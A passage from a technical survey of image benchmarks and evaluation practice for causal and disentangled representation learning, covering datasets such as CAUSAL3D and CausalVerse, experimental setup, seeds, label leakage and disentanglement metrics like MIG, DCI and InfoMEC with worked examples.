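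CausalCircuit has one causal graph, while *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) has 13 graph structures across 19 sets of 10,000 samples, each set with two to five variables. Eight sets show physical scenes: springs, parabolas, water flow, reflection, a seesaw, a convex lens, a magnet and a pendulum. The other eleven use invented rules to link the dimensions of spheres, cuboids and cones. For example, a sphere's radius might determine a cuboid's height.

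Blender renders the scenes from several viewpoints, and the physical scenes have either real or virtual backgrounds. Every image has a matching row in a table of factor values, so a researcher can first run a causal discovery method on the table. If the method cannot find the graph from the true factors, a better encoder will not help. Liu and colleagues ran such methods on the tables and found that accuracy generally fell as the number of variables rose from two to five.

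The physical scenes need more care than Causal3DIdent because their causal links are deterministic. In the spring scene, Hooke's law gives the deformation as X = W/k, where W is the weight of a block and k is the stiffness of the spring. Liu and colleagues draw W and k at random and calculate X from them, so W = 6 and k = 3 always give X = 2.

So the table has three columns, but only two quantities vary freely. All its rows lie on a surface in the space of W, k and X, and a combination such as W = 6, k = 3 and X = 5 never occurs. A theorem that requires a positive density over all three factors does not apply, but it can apply to W and k alone if X is treated as a consequence of them. Similarly, two of the four quantities in Joshi and colleagues' heated resistor are enough to describe it.

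The image must also contain enough information to recover each factor. A weight W of 12 on a spring of stiffness k = 6 also gives a deformation of 2, so an encoder cannot infer the weight from the deformation alone. It can recover W and k only if something else in the picture, such as the size of the block, indicates the weight.

Liu and colleagues compare CAUSAL3D with earlier sets in a table that is unreliable on Causal3DIdent. They misattribute Causal3DIdent to the paper that introduced 3DIdent and mark the dataset's causal links as linear and physically consistent. The links between spotlight and object position are nonlinear because they use sines and cosines, and none of the dataset's links is physical.

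### CausalVerse

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks are either simple enough to check or realistic, but not both. CausalVerse is their attempt to be both. It has 24 scenes in four groups: four of people in indoor settings, ten of physical processes, five of robots handling objects or moving about, and five of city traffic. Four of the physical scenes use still images and the other six use videos.

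The number of factors ranges from 3 in the simplest scene to 129 in the largest. For videos, this is the number per frame, so a whole clip has far more recorded values. Some factors, such as an object's mass, stay fixed throughout a clip, while others, such as its position, change from frame to frame.

The causal links come from different sources in different groups. In the physics and robot scenes, they come from physical laws. In the simplest of these scenes, a ray of light passes from air into an ink solution and bends according to Snell's law, sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂. If the ray arrives at 45 degrees and the solution's refractive index n₂ is 1.4, it continues at about 30 degrees. As with the spring in CAUSAL3D, two of the three factors determine the third.

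In a richer example, a cylinder rests on a spring. The cylinder's mass is proportional to hr², where h is its height and r its radius, and the spring's compression is proportional to the mass divided by the spring's stiffness. Doubling the radius therefore quadruples both the mass and the compression. Stiffness is not directly visible, but an encoder could in principle compute it from the cylinder's dimensions and the spring's length.

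In the traffic scenes, the causal links follow social rules, such as stopping at red lights and keeping a safe distance. All five towns share one causal graph but differ in road layout, traffic flow and the number of pedestrians. The scenes with people have 19 factors and an invented graph in which, for example, gender influences clothing style. Chen and colleagues state that this graph does not represent real causal relations. Realistic images therefore don't imply a realistic causal graph, since the people look far more lifelike than a ball on a slope even though the ball's behaviour has the better claim to be causal.

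Published figures for the size of CausalVerse differ by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues report about 3 million video frames in their abstract but 300 million in the body of the paper. The larger figure also appears on the *CausalVerse* project page and in *Causality meets reality* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the paper's authors work.

The smaller figure for CausalVerse, 3 million frames, is almost certainly a slip. The dataset has about 140,000 videos that last between 3 and 32 seconds, so 3 million frames would be about 21 per video, or 7 frames per second even if every video lasted only 3 seconds. Three hundred million would be about 2,100 per video, which is too many for one camera at ordinary frame rates, since even a 32-second clip would need 67 frames per second. But many scenes have four or five viewpoints, and some also have separate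 depth images. If the count includes all of these streams, 300 million is plausible and the better figure, as a rough total of frames rather than distinct moments.

CausalVerse's most useful feature is that researchers can change how it generates data. For example, one family of methods learns from differences between environments and needs at least 2n + 1 environments, where n is the number of factors whose distribution changes. With two such factors, that means five environments, but the standard still-image physics scenes have only four views. Chen and colleagues therefore generated another 40,040 images of the cylinder and spring with enough views to meet the condition. Researchers can run the same method on both versions to see how much of a poor score comes from having too few environments.

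Other settings change one mechanism at a time. In the falling-object scene, a user can set gravity to 4.9, 9.8 or 14.7 metres per second squared. An object dropped from rest then falls about 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8 metres in the first half second, while the causal graph stays the same. In traffic, a user can increase the distance drivers keep, which makes them brake earlier. Users can also overwrite a quantity such as a spring's stiffness partway through a video and compare the frames before and after this intervention.

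The interval between recorded frames can also be changed, for instance from 0.02 to 0.10 seconds. A longer interval leaves the simulated events unchanged but can hide their order. If one car brakes and the next responds within the same interval, cause and effect first appear in the same frame. A method that looks for causes only in earlier frames will then miss the link.

All of these image sets are simulated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people wrote the causal graphs and that the images lack natural noise, such as variation between sensors. Researchers who need images from a real camera have to accept far fewer factors, as in Gamella and colleagues' experiment with polarised light.

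Adjustable data also make a benchmark's name less informative. Two papers can both use the cylinder and spring from CausalVerse and still train on different distributions. The same could happen with Causal3DIdent, because its graph is used only to sample the factors. Anyone can sample them from a different graph, render the same seven objects and keep the name. A paper that uses either set should therefore report the graph, the distribution of each factor and any interventions.

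## Setting up a run and choosing what the learner sees

After picking an image set, a researcher must decide what the learner will see, how to build any pairs it needs, how long the code should be, how to split the images, how to choose settings and how many runs to make. In most of these decisions, it is easy to make the mistake of relying on the recorded factors, which come with these images but would not be available for ordinary photographs.

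### Supervision

Supervision here means anything the learner receives beyond a pile of unrelated images.

| Supervision | What the learner receives | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Single images | Any image set |
| Pairs | Two images that share some factors | MPI3D-Complex, 3DIdent, Causal3DIdent |
| Captions | An image and a text about the same scene | Multimodal3DIdent |
| Intervention labels | Which factor someone changed, but not its value | Temporal Causal3DIdent |
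| Factor labels | The recorded values for a few images | Any set with a factor record |

Single images are the hardest case because they do not determine the factors unless the model's biases help. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) trains an image generator that starts from plain noise plus a structured code, and encourages the code to form clusters. This preference for clusters is one such bias, and it helps only if the true factors have a similar structure.

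Learners that receive pairs of images usually use contrastive learning. The encoder learns to give the two images in a pair similar codes and to give unrelated images, called negative examples, different codes.

One apparatus can supply several kinds of supervision, as Gamella and colleagues showed with their light source and polarisers. For one method, they shifted each of the five factors in turn and took 10,000 photographs per condition, plus 10,000 with no shift. For another, they pooled 60,000 such observations and treated the photograph, the light-source readings and the two angle-sensor readings as four views of the same scene. For CITRIS, they recorded a sequence of 100,000 photographs and noted at each step which factor, if any, they had changed. They did not rank the three methods because each needs different data and has different goals.

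Even when the method under test never sees the factor labels, training a network on all of them shows how well the chosen architecture can recover the factors from the images. When von Kügelgen and colleagues ran this check on MPI3D-real, the network consistently recovered five of the seven factors, but not object shape or size, even in unaltered images. A low score for shape from an unsupervised method with the same architecture would therefore be weak evidence against the method.

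### Building pairs from stored images

A fully crossed dataset has an image for every combination of factor values, so it already contains any partner needed to form a pair. In MPI3D-Complex, image 200,000 shows a large green croissant from camera 2. Subtracting 2 × 4,800 from the index gives image 190,400, which was taken from camera 0 and has the same values for all other recorded factors.

3DIdent has continuous factors, so exact partners are almost never in the file. Zimmermann and colleagues build approximate ones:

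1. Take a stored image with factor values z.
2. Draw the values z′ that its partner should have, from a normal or Laplace distribution around z.
3. Search the 250,000 stored images for the one whose factor values are closest to z′ in straight-line distance.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the same lookup for Causal3DIdent, but redraw only the factors they treat as style. Each new value is drawn from a normal distribution around the old one, with standard deviation 1, truncated between −1 and 1.

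Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of images only approximates the intended distribution. Scaling the ten factors to run from −1 to 1 allows a rough estimate of the error. The factors then fill a box of volume 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with about 244 images per unit of volume. A ten-dimensional ball of radius r has volume 2.55r¹⁰, so it holds about 623r¹⁰ images on average. It has an even chance of containing at least one image when this average is 0.69, which gives r ≈ 0.51. Spread over ten factors, that is about 0.51/√10 = 0.16 per factor, or 8 per cent of its range, and somewhat more near the edges of the box. Rendering more images hardly helps, because halving the error would take 1,024 times as many.

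The error also limits how small a change can be. If each factor should change with a standard deviation of 0.1, the intended partner lies about 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 from the original. All other stored images are likely to be farther from the original than that, so the search will nearly always return the original itself unless the researcher excludes it.

How much this matters depends on the theorem being tested. Zimmermann and colleagues let all the factors change, so the lookup mainly distorts the distribution of the changes. Their encoder still came close to a supervised one. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) uses the same lookup and describes its 3DIdent experiment as a test under partially violated assumptions. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues is formally stricter because it requires the content to be exactly equal in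 both views. If only the hues should change, the nearest stored image will usually also have a slightly different object position and rotation. Restricting the search to one object class keeps the class exactly the same, but it leaves only about a seventh of the images and raises the error in the other factors by about a fifth.

Giving the content factors more weight in the distance partly fixes the problem, because more of the error then falls on style, which was going to change anyway. Rendering the missing partners would remove the error. Making Causal3DIdent took von Kügelgen and colleagues about 150 hours on one graphics processor, so rendering one exact partner per image would take about as long again.

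Cropping an image or distorting its colours needs no lookup, but it gives less control over the factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that rotating the whole image affects the object's position as well as its rotation. Colour distortion also produces colour combinations that the renderer never makes, because Causal3DIdent varies only hue.

### The size of the code

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the effect of code length on simulated data with five content and five style variables, using a small random network as the mixing function. When the code had fewer than five numbers, it held a lower-dimensional mixture of the content. When it had more than five, the extra numbers encoded some style, because the training objective rewards codes whose values are widely spread and adding style spreads them further.

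Setting the code size equal to the number of content variables is not always right either. When the content variables were correlated, three numbers captured nearly all of the content. A five-number code therefore had spare capacity, and the share of style variance it explained rose from 6 to 37 per cent.

The right code length is harder to know on images because it depends on which factors the views share. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used five numbers for MPI3D-real and eight for Causal3DIdent, where other lengths mostly gave similar results. Locatello and colleagues used ten for every dataset. Gamella and colleagues gave CITRIS sixteen numbers for five factors, and cutting the code to five did not improve its final score. Setting the length equal to the number of recorded factors is common, but a person with unlabelled photographs would have to guess that number. Reporting results for several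 lengths avoids this problem.

The range of the code matters too. If pairs differ by normally distributed changes, an encoder with an unbounded code can rotate the factors, as explained earlier. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried confining the code to a box whose size the network learns. Rotating a filled box pushes its corners outside the original boundaries, so this restriction helps align the code with the factors.

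Finally, the researcher has to decide which layer's output to treat as the code. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, only the hues were meant to change between views, so the encoder should have kept the object's z coordinate as content. The final layer explained 15 per cent of the variance in z, while the layer before it, which outputs 100 numbers, explained 88 per cent. They suspect that training used too few negative examples, which would let the encoder drop some content without penalty. Lookup errors may also have contributed, since z always differed slightly between the two views. Their theorem concerns the final layer, so a test of the theorem should score that layer, but someone who only wants the information should look at both.

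### Splitting the images

Zimmermann and colleagues set aside 25,000 images of 3DIdent for testing and note that earlier work, including that of Locatello and colleagues, had no such test set. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also held out 25,000 images of Causal3DIdent. The probe needs its own split because it should not be scored on the images used to fit it. Any lookup of partners during training should search only the training images.

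A random split is an easy test on a fully crossed set because nearly every test image has a nearly identical image in the training data. Most images in MPI3D-Complex have four neighbours that differ by a single step of one arm joint. If 80 per cent of the images are chosen at random for training, the chance that all four neighbours of a test image are missing from the training data is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Holding out a combination, such as all 28,800 images of a green croissant, tests whether the encoder can handle a combination it has not seen. A paper should state which split it used, because the resulting scores measure different abilities.

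Sequences need more care to split, because consecutive frames look alike. Gamella and colleagues used the first 80,000 photographs of their 100,000-photograph sequence for training, the next 10,000 for validation and the last 10,000 for testing. They collected another 1,000 photographs with independently drawn factors for the final scores. For the method that learns from shifted factors, they instead gave each part of the split the same share of images from every condition.

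### Choosing settings without the labels

The largest study of this problem is now several years old. Locatello and colleagues (2018) compared six methods, all of them variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short noisy code and rebuilds the image from it. Each variant adds its own pressure towards disentanglement, and a setting controls how strong that pressure is. They tried six strengths of each method on seven image sets with 50 random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting weights. That makes

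6 × 6 × 7 × 50 = 12,600 models,

which took about two and a half years of processor time, or under two hours per model.

They then tested how well a model's training setup predicted its disentanglement score. The method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. In many cases, a model trained with a poor setting and a good seed scored higher than one trained with a good setting and a bad seed.

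These percentages are specific to that experiment. All the models shared one architecture, four of the seven datasets were dSprites or altered versions of it, and a wider range of strengths would have given settings a larger share. The study also predates most methods that learn from pairs. Its result about seeds is still worth taking seriously because it is based on 50 runs per setting, far more than in most papers.

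Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to pick good models without labels. They found no regularization strength that was reliably best across methods and datasets, so they had no rule of thumb for choosing one. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify good models either.

The remaining idea was to find good settings on a labelled set and carry them over to an unlabelled one. Locatello and colleagues measured how often a setting chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen model, where pure chance would give about 50 per cent:

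| Where the chosen setting was used | Same metric | Random metric |
|---|---|---|
| Same image set, new seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Another image set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

On the same dataset with the same metric, the chosen setting was still the worse choice about one time in five. On a different dataset, it was little better than a guess. Settings carried over between dSprites and a coloured version of it, but knowing a good setting does not let the user predict which seed will turn out well.

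Later proposals choose models by comparing seeds or by using a small number of labels. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2020) rank models by how closely their codes agree with those from other seeds, assuming that disentangled codes resemble one another more than entangled ones do. This needs no labels, but models that share a bias can also agree on the wrong factors. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2020) found that labels for well under one per cent of the images can be enough to choose among models. Getting that many labels is often practical, but the method is then no longer unsupervised, and a fair comparison would give competing methods the same labels.

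### How labels leak in

The simplest leak is to tune a method on the same score that the paper reports. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the Locatello study, argues that this can substantially bias the results. If labels are available for choosing a model, they are also available for training one, so the method should be compared with methods that use labels.

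Other leaks are easier to miss. According to Gamella and colleagues, the original CITRIS experiments chose models during training with a "triplet" loss, which requires the true factors and an additional purpose-made dataset, neither of which someone with real data would have. Gamella and colleagues chose by the ordinary training loss instead, and saw no sign in intermediate results that this led to worse models. CITRIS also needs to know which factor each intervention targeted, but unlike the use of the triplet loss, this is an explicit assumption of its theory.

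Gamella and colleagues did keep two other aids from the original experiments. They gave the multiview method the correct list of which parts of the code the views share, although it could have learned the list. The method that learns a causal graph returns a weight for every possible arrow, and only arrows with weights above a threshold count. They set the threshold so that the learned graph had as many arrows as the true one, and point out that this is impossible when the true graph is unknown. Both choices make the task easier, so they can't explain the methods' poor results on the photographs.

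Using labels to tune a probe, as von Kügelgen and colleagues did, is not a leak, because the probe is part of the measurement and not the method. It is sensible to keep the factor file away from the training code and to write down the rule for choosing a model before opening the file.

### Seeds

Zimmermann and colleagues ran three seeds per setting on 3DIdent, and von Kügelgen and colleagues did the same on Causal3DIdent. Gamella and colleagues ran five, as did Sumba and colleagues for their clustering test on handwritten digits. Three runs are enough to show that a method is unstable, but give only a rough idea of how unstable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard error of their average is 0.58 standard deviations with three runs, 0.45 with five, and 0.14 with 50.

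Reporting only the best run is much worse than running few seeds. The best of five normally distributed scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is about 2.2 above it, so a method can appear to improve just because someone ran it more often. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that a single good run shows only that a good model exists, which does not help a user find it.

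The number after the ± sign also needs explaining, because it does not always measure variation across seeds. In the experiment where only the hues changed, von Kügelgen and colleagues report an R² of 0.59 ± 0.33 for object position. Their full results give 0.81 for x, 0.81 for y and 0.15 for z, each with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across seeds. Nearly all of the 0.33 therefore comes from the gap between z and the other two coordinates, not from instability across seeds.

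## Scoring a representation when the factors are independent

A score measures how well the codes match the recorded factor values over many test images, and is a single number, usually between 0 and 1. The scores in this section suit datasets with independent factors, such as MPI3D-Complex.

A code can match the factors in more than one way. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, separate three properties:

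- a code is modular if each of its numbers reflects at most one factor;
- it is compact if each factor takes up only one code number;
- it is explicit if a probe can recover the factor values from it.

A code that stores every factor twice is modular but not compact. If a single number stores both the size and the colour of an object, and no other number stores either, the code is compact but not modular.

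### Holding one factor fixed

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores share their names with two training methods, whose inventors proposed them. Both scores use groups of images that have one factor value in common, which are easy to find in a fully crossed set. The BetaVAE score takes three steps:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as object colour, and draw pairs of images that have the same colour but may differ in everything else.
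2. Take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair and average it over the pairs. A code number that stores only colour has an average difference of zero.
3. Repeat this many times, then train a linear classifier to tell from the average differences which factor the images shared.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. On MPI3D-Complex, random guessing is right one time in seven, so a raw score of 0.14 means the code didn't help the classifier.

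To compute the FactorVAE score, the researcher divides each code number by its standard deviation over the whole set, draws a group of images that share one factor value, and notes which code number varies least within the group. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) explains that the division keeps each number's scale from affecting the choice. After many rounds, a majority vote links each code number to the factor that was most often fixed when that number varied least. The score is the share of rounds in which this link gives the right factor. The researcher has to leave out code numbers that never change, because their standard deviation is zero.

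Both scores can be perfect for an entangled code. Take the ball scene again, with the ball's position z₁ and the lamp's hue z₂ as independent standard Gaussians, and suppose that the encoder returns

w₁ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, w₂ = 0.8z₂ − 0.6z₁.

Moving the ball changes both w₁ and w₂. But among images with the same ball position, w₁ has a variance of 0.36 and w₂ a variance of 0.64, while among images with the same lamp hue the two variances swap. With large enough groups, w₁ therefore always varies least when the position is fixed and w₂ when the lamp hue is fixed, so the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores are both 1. Carbonneau and colleagues found a perfect BetaVAE score even for a code in which every number was an equal blend of two factors, because the classifier could recognise each factor by the pair of numbers that changed least.

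### Comparing the best code number with the runner-up

For each continuous factor and each code number, SAP (separated attribute predictability) measures the share of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit on that number alone explains. The score for a factor is the highest share minus the second highest, and the overall SAP is the average over factors. In the example above, w₁ explains 64 per cent of the variance in the ball's position and w₂ explains 36 per cent, so SAP is 0.28, although the same code gets a perfect FactorVAE score.

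For categorical factors such as object shape, the score uses a decision tree's accuracy instead of explained variance. This lowers the maximum score for factors with few values, unless the researcher rescales the accuracies. Object size in MPI3D-Complex has two values, so a decision tree is right half the time even when it uses a code number that carries no information about size. Subtracting this chance accuracy means that even a flawless code scores only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for size, and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the four shapes.

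The mutual information gap (MIG) avoids the straight-line fit. Mutual information, I(v; z), is the amount by which knowing a code number z reduces the uncertainty about a factor v, and the entropy H(v) is the uncertainty to begin with. For each factor,

MIG = (I(v; best code number) − I(v; second-best code number)) / H(v).

Shape in MPI3D-Complex has four equally frequent values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the best code number gives 1.5 bits of information about shape and the second best gives 0.5, the MIG for shape is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

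MIG measures compactness, so it does not penalise a code number for being the most informative one about two factors. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, use two-valued factors to show how this can reverse a comparison. Their images are equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. The first code number is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random with equal probability for the rest, so it matches the colour 75 per cent of the time and the shape equally often. The second code number is noise. The first carries 0.19 bits of information about each factor, so the MIG is 0.19.

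Suppose the second number improves until it predicts the shape correctly 70 per cent of the time, which amounts to 0.12 bits of information, and still carries no information about colour. The code is closer to having one number per factor, but the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07 and the average MIG falls to 0.13. Mahon and colleagues report that SAP and DCI fall as well. They propose instead matching all factors to code numbers at once, with no number used twice.

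They also object that these scores assess each code number separately. Suppose one number stores an object's size, and two others are random bits that agree when the object is small and differ when it is large. Neither bit alone carries information about size, so the MIG for size can still be 1, although the two bits together hold a complete second copy of the size.

Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. Mahon and colleagues tested a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose training more strongly favours independent code numbers, on an unspecified version of MPI3D. A small neural network that read the whole code predicted the factors with 91 per cent accuracy on average, against 51 per cent for a linear classifier. Removing the code number matched to a factor lowered the neural network's accuracy by only about 20 percentage points. The other numbers therefore held much of the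 same information, and the linear classifier's lower accuracy suggests that much of it was in nonlinear combinations.

### DCI and a worked example

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. A researcher trains a probe to predict every factor from the whole code, then records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of the i-th number in the code for predicting factor j. This importance is the size of the weight in a linear probe, or the improvement from splitting on that number in a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

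With K factors, let pᵢⱼ be Rᵢⱼ divided by the total of row i. The disentanglement of code number i is one minus the entropy of its row, with logarithms to base K:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

Dᵢ is 1 if code number i matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all factors. The overall D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by row totals so that rarely used numbers have little effect. Completeness, C, applies the same calculation to columns, with the count of code numbers as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness, I, is how well the probe predicts the factors on held-out images.

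Suppose that three code numbers have the following importances for the ball scene:

| | Ball position | Ball hue | Lamp hue | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code number 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Code number 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Code number 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Completeness of the factor | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.04 | |

For code 1, the calculation is 1 + 0.90 log₃ 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 log₃ 0.05 = 1 − 0.09 − 0.27 = 0.64. All three rows have the same total, so the weights are equal and D is the plain mean, about 0.40.

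That is a low score for a code that looks fairly clean. Code number 1 has 90 per cent of its importance on one factor, and code number 2 has 80 per cent. But entropy rises steeply when even a little importance falls on other factors, so the remaining 10 per cent lowers code number 1's score by more than a third. The completeness of 0.18 is less surprising, because no code number mainly represents the lamp.

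The result also depends on whether the importances are first scaled so that each factor's column adds up to 1, which papers rarely mention. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) includes this step, but the formulas in the review by Carbonneau and colleagues do not. With scaling, the barely encoded lamp hue counts as much as each of the other factors, and D for the same table drops from 0.40 to 0.18.

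The scaling changes D most when the code omits factors. If a single code number stores one of ten factors and nothing stores the rest, D is 1 without the scaling. With the scaling, that number gets an importance of 1 for every factor, including those it cannot predict, and D is 0. This may be why Joshi and colleagues state in one place that D stays perfect when nine of ten factors are lost and in another that it declines steadily as factors are lost.

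Eastwood and colleagues prove that if D, C and I are all 1, the code has as many numbers as there are factors, and the probe is linear, then the code recovers the factors up to order and sign. If the probe is instead nonlinear, invertible and differentiable, each factor may also be transformed by its own invertible function. This second result requires that an importance of zero always means the probe does not use that number at all. No trained network reaches perfect scores, and the theorem does not cover lower ones, such as a D of 0.9.

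### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC partly to avoid DCI's dependence on a probe. They compute the mutual information between every factor and every code number and divide it by the factor's entropy. For each code number, they then take the largest entry as a share of the number's total. InfoM, the modularity score, is the average share, rescaled so that an even spread over all K factors gives 0:

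InfoM = (average share − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

InfoC does the same for each factor across the numbers in the code. InfoE, the explicitness score, measures how well a linear probe predicts each factor from the whole code. For continuous factors, InfoE is R².

If the entries in the worked example were normalised mutual informations instead of importances, the shares would be 0.90, 0.80 and 0.45, averaging 0.717. InfoM would be (0.717 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.575, well above the D of 0.40. InfoM falls in proportion to a leak, whereas D uses entropy and drops steeply at first, so a code with a given InfoM is not as clean as a code with the same value of D.

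Unused code numbers need more care in InfoM than in DCI because InfoM weights every number equally. Suppose a code has one perfect number for each of the seven factors of MPI3D-Complex, plus seven numbers that contain only faint noise. The noisy numbers carry about equally little information on every factor, so they would pull InfoM down to about one half. Hsu and colleagues therefore drop any continuous code number whose range is less than a twentieth of the largest range. They call this threshold a heuristic, and a number just above it still counts in full.

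### Where the scores disagree

The table shows five hand-built codes. The first three are from Carbonneau and colleagues, and the other two, built from three factors, are from Zhang and Sugiyama's *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023). DCI in the first three rows uses a random forest.

| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | SAP | MIG | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each angle as its sine and cosine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
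| Two copies of each factor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Four copies of each factor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Rotated factors | 0.96 | 0.34 | not tested | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The same code for every image | 0.33 | 0.33 | not tested | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The codes with copies keep all the information about the factors without mixing them, but their MIG is 0 because the second-best code number for each factor is as informative as the best. MIG is 0 whether there are two copies or four, while completeness falls as copies are added. With eight code numbers in total, completeness is 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 for two copies and 1 − log₈ 4 = 0.33 for four. InfoC would be lower, at 0.43 and 0.14.

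Sine and cosine are a sensible way to store a circular factor such as orientation in dSprites. A single number would have to jump somewhere on the circle, giving nearly identical images very different codes. The arm joints of MPI3D don't have this problem because they turn through only 180 degrees. The MIG is 0 because sine and cosine carry equal information about the angle. The SAP of 0.6 is an artifact of fitting straight lines. For angles spread evenly from 0 to 2π, a linear fit on the sine explains 6/π² = 0.61 of the variance and a linear fit on the cosine explains none, although the two numbers are equally useful. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that compactness matters less than modularity in practice, because circular factors are sensibly stored as two numbers and concepts such as lighting need several.

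The rotated code scores well on the BetaVAE metric and badly on most others. Its FactorVAE score is close to chance, whereas the 37-degree rotation above would score 1, so the score may depend on the angle. Implementations also differ. Zhang and Sugiyama report a FactorVAE score of 0 for a code they call misaligned, which gets the maximum score on MIG and DCI. If that code only has the factors in the wrong order, a majority vote would have corrected for this, so their implementation probably matches each number in the code to a factor by position.

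InfoMEC and DCI can also rank trained networks differently on real photographs. Hsu and colleagues scored networks with both on the version of MPI3D with complex shapes. A β-TCVAE, a relative of the β-VAE that penalises dependence among code numbers more directly, scored higher than the β-VAE on InfoM (0.51 against 0.45) but lower on D (0.22 against 0.31). Over all their networks and image sets, the rank correlation between the two families of metrics was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. These correlations are fairly high, but a paper comparing two similar methods could still favour either one, depending on the metric it used.

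To see how this affects model selection, Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with six regularization strengths and six code lengths on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, then ranked the 36 models by each score. Some pairs of scores agreed, but many rankings were only weakly related and some were negatively correlated, even for scores meant to measure the same property. Visual inspection does not resolve these disagreements. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) cites a qualitative study whose results did not match the standard scores.

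### Probes, bins and sample sizes

The probe can change a DCI score more than the choice of representation does. Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of MPI3D-real as if they were a code, and compared them with a β-VAE:

| Probe | D of raw pixels | D of the β-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Linear classifier on random features | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.39 |

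With a random forest as the probe, unprocessed photographs score more than twice as high on disentanglement as the output of a method designed for it. This is probably because the forest can pick out a few pixels for each factor, such as a patch of background for the background colour. The pixels' completeness under the same probe is only 0.41, and they use thousands of numbers to represent seven factors.

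D and C also depend heavily on how deep the trees may grow, according to Hsu and colleagues, who found that both scores are easy to overestimate when the depth isn't tuned for accuracy. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that an overfitted forest lowers both scores. These findings are compatible because a very shallow tree can use only a few code numbers, while a very deep one also splits on irrelevant ones. The lasso, a linear probe with a penalty on its weights, can overestimate completeness because it discards redundant copies. Carbonneau and colleagues used it on codes that stored every factor four times and got a completeness of 1.

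Explicitness also depends on the probe. With a linear probe on MPI3D-Complex, Hsu and colleagues' quantised autoencoder, which allows each code number only ten values, scored lower than a plain autoencoder (0.63 against 0.72). With a random forest, it scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.83). Eastwood and colleagues suggest plotting prediction error against probe capacity and scoring how quickly the error falls. On MPI3D-real, this ease-of-use score had a 0.96 correlation with how well simple linear predictors performed on other tasks, while D and C correlated with it much more weakly.

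Scores based on mutual information require choosing an estimator instead of a probe. The usual method sorts each continuous code number into bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each factor value. Stretching a code number by an invertible function leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but with bins of equal width, a strong stretch pushes most images into the middle bins and lowers the estimate. Bins that hold equal numbers of images avoid this problem if the stretch preserves order. *GDLAM* (2026), which studies robot actions, uses 20 such bins.

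Binning also makes the average estimate of mutual information positive when a factor and a code number are unrelated. A standard approximation puts this error at (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N) nats, where a is the number of factor values, b the number of bins and N the number of images. With 20 bins and 1,000 images, the error for a 40-step arm angle is about 39 × 19/2,000 = 0.37 nats, a tenth of the factor's entropy. For object size it is only 0.01 nats, little more than 1 per cent of the entropy. With 10,000 images, both errors are ten times smaller. Much of this error cancels in MIG, which is a difference, but it remains in a ratio such as InfoM.

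Hsu and colleagues found that binning changed InfoM and InfoC drastically, so they switched to an estimator based on distances between neighbouring points, which was stable across its settings. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) reports results from two estimators. Their values differ, but they rank the methods consistently, so rankings may hold across estimators even if scores from papers that use different estimators can't be compared.

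In artificial tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, most scores stabilized with about 1,000 images, although random forests needed more images than linear probes did. Small samples are riskier when the code is long. Joshi and colleagues also found that adding numbers to the code can inflate D without changing how mixed the factors are. For a linearly entangled code, D rose from about 0.42 when the code had 1.5 times as many numbers as there were factors to about 0.80 when it had ten times as many.

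### What to report together

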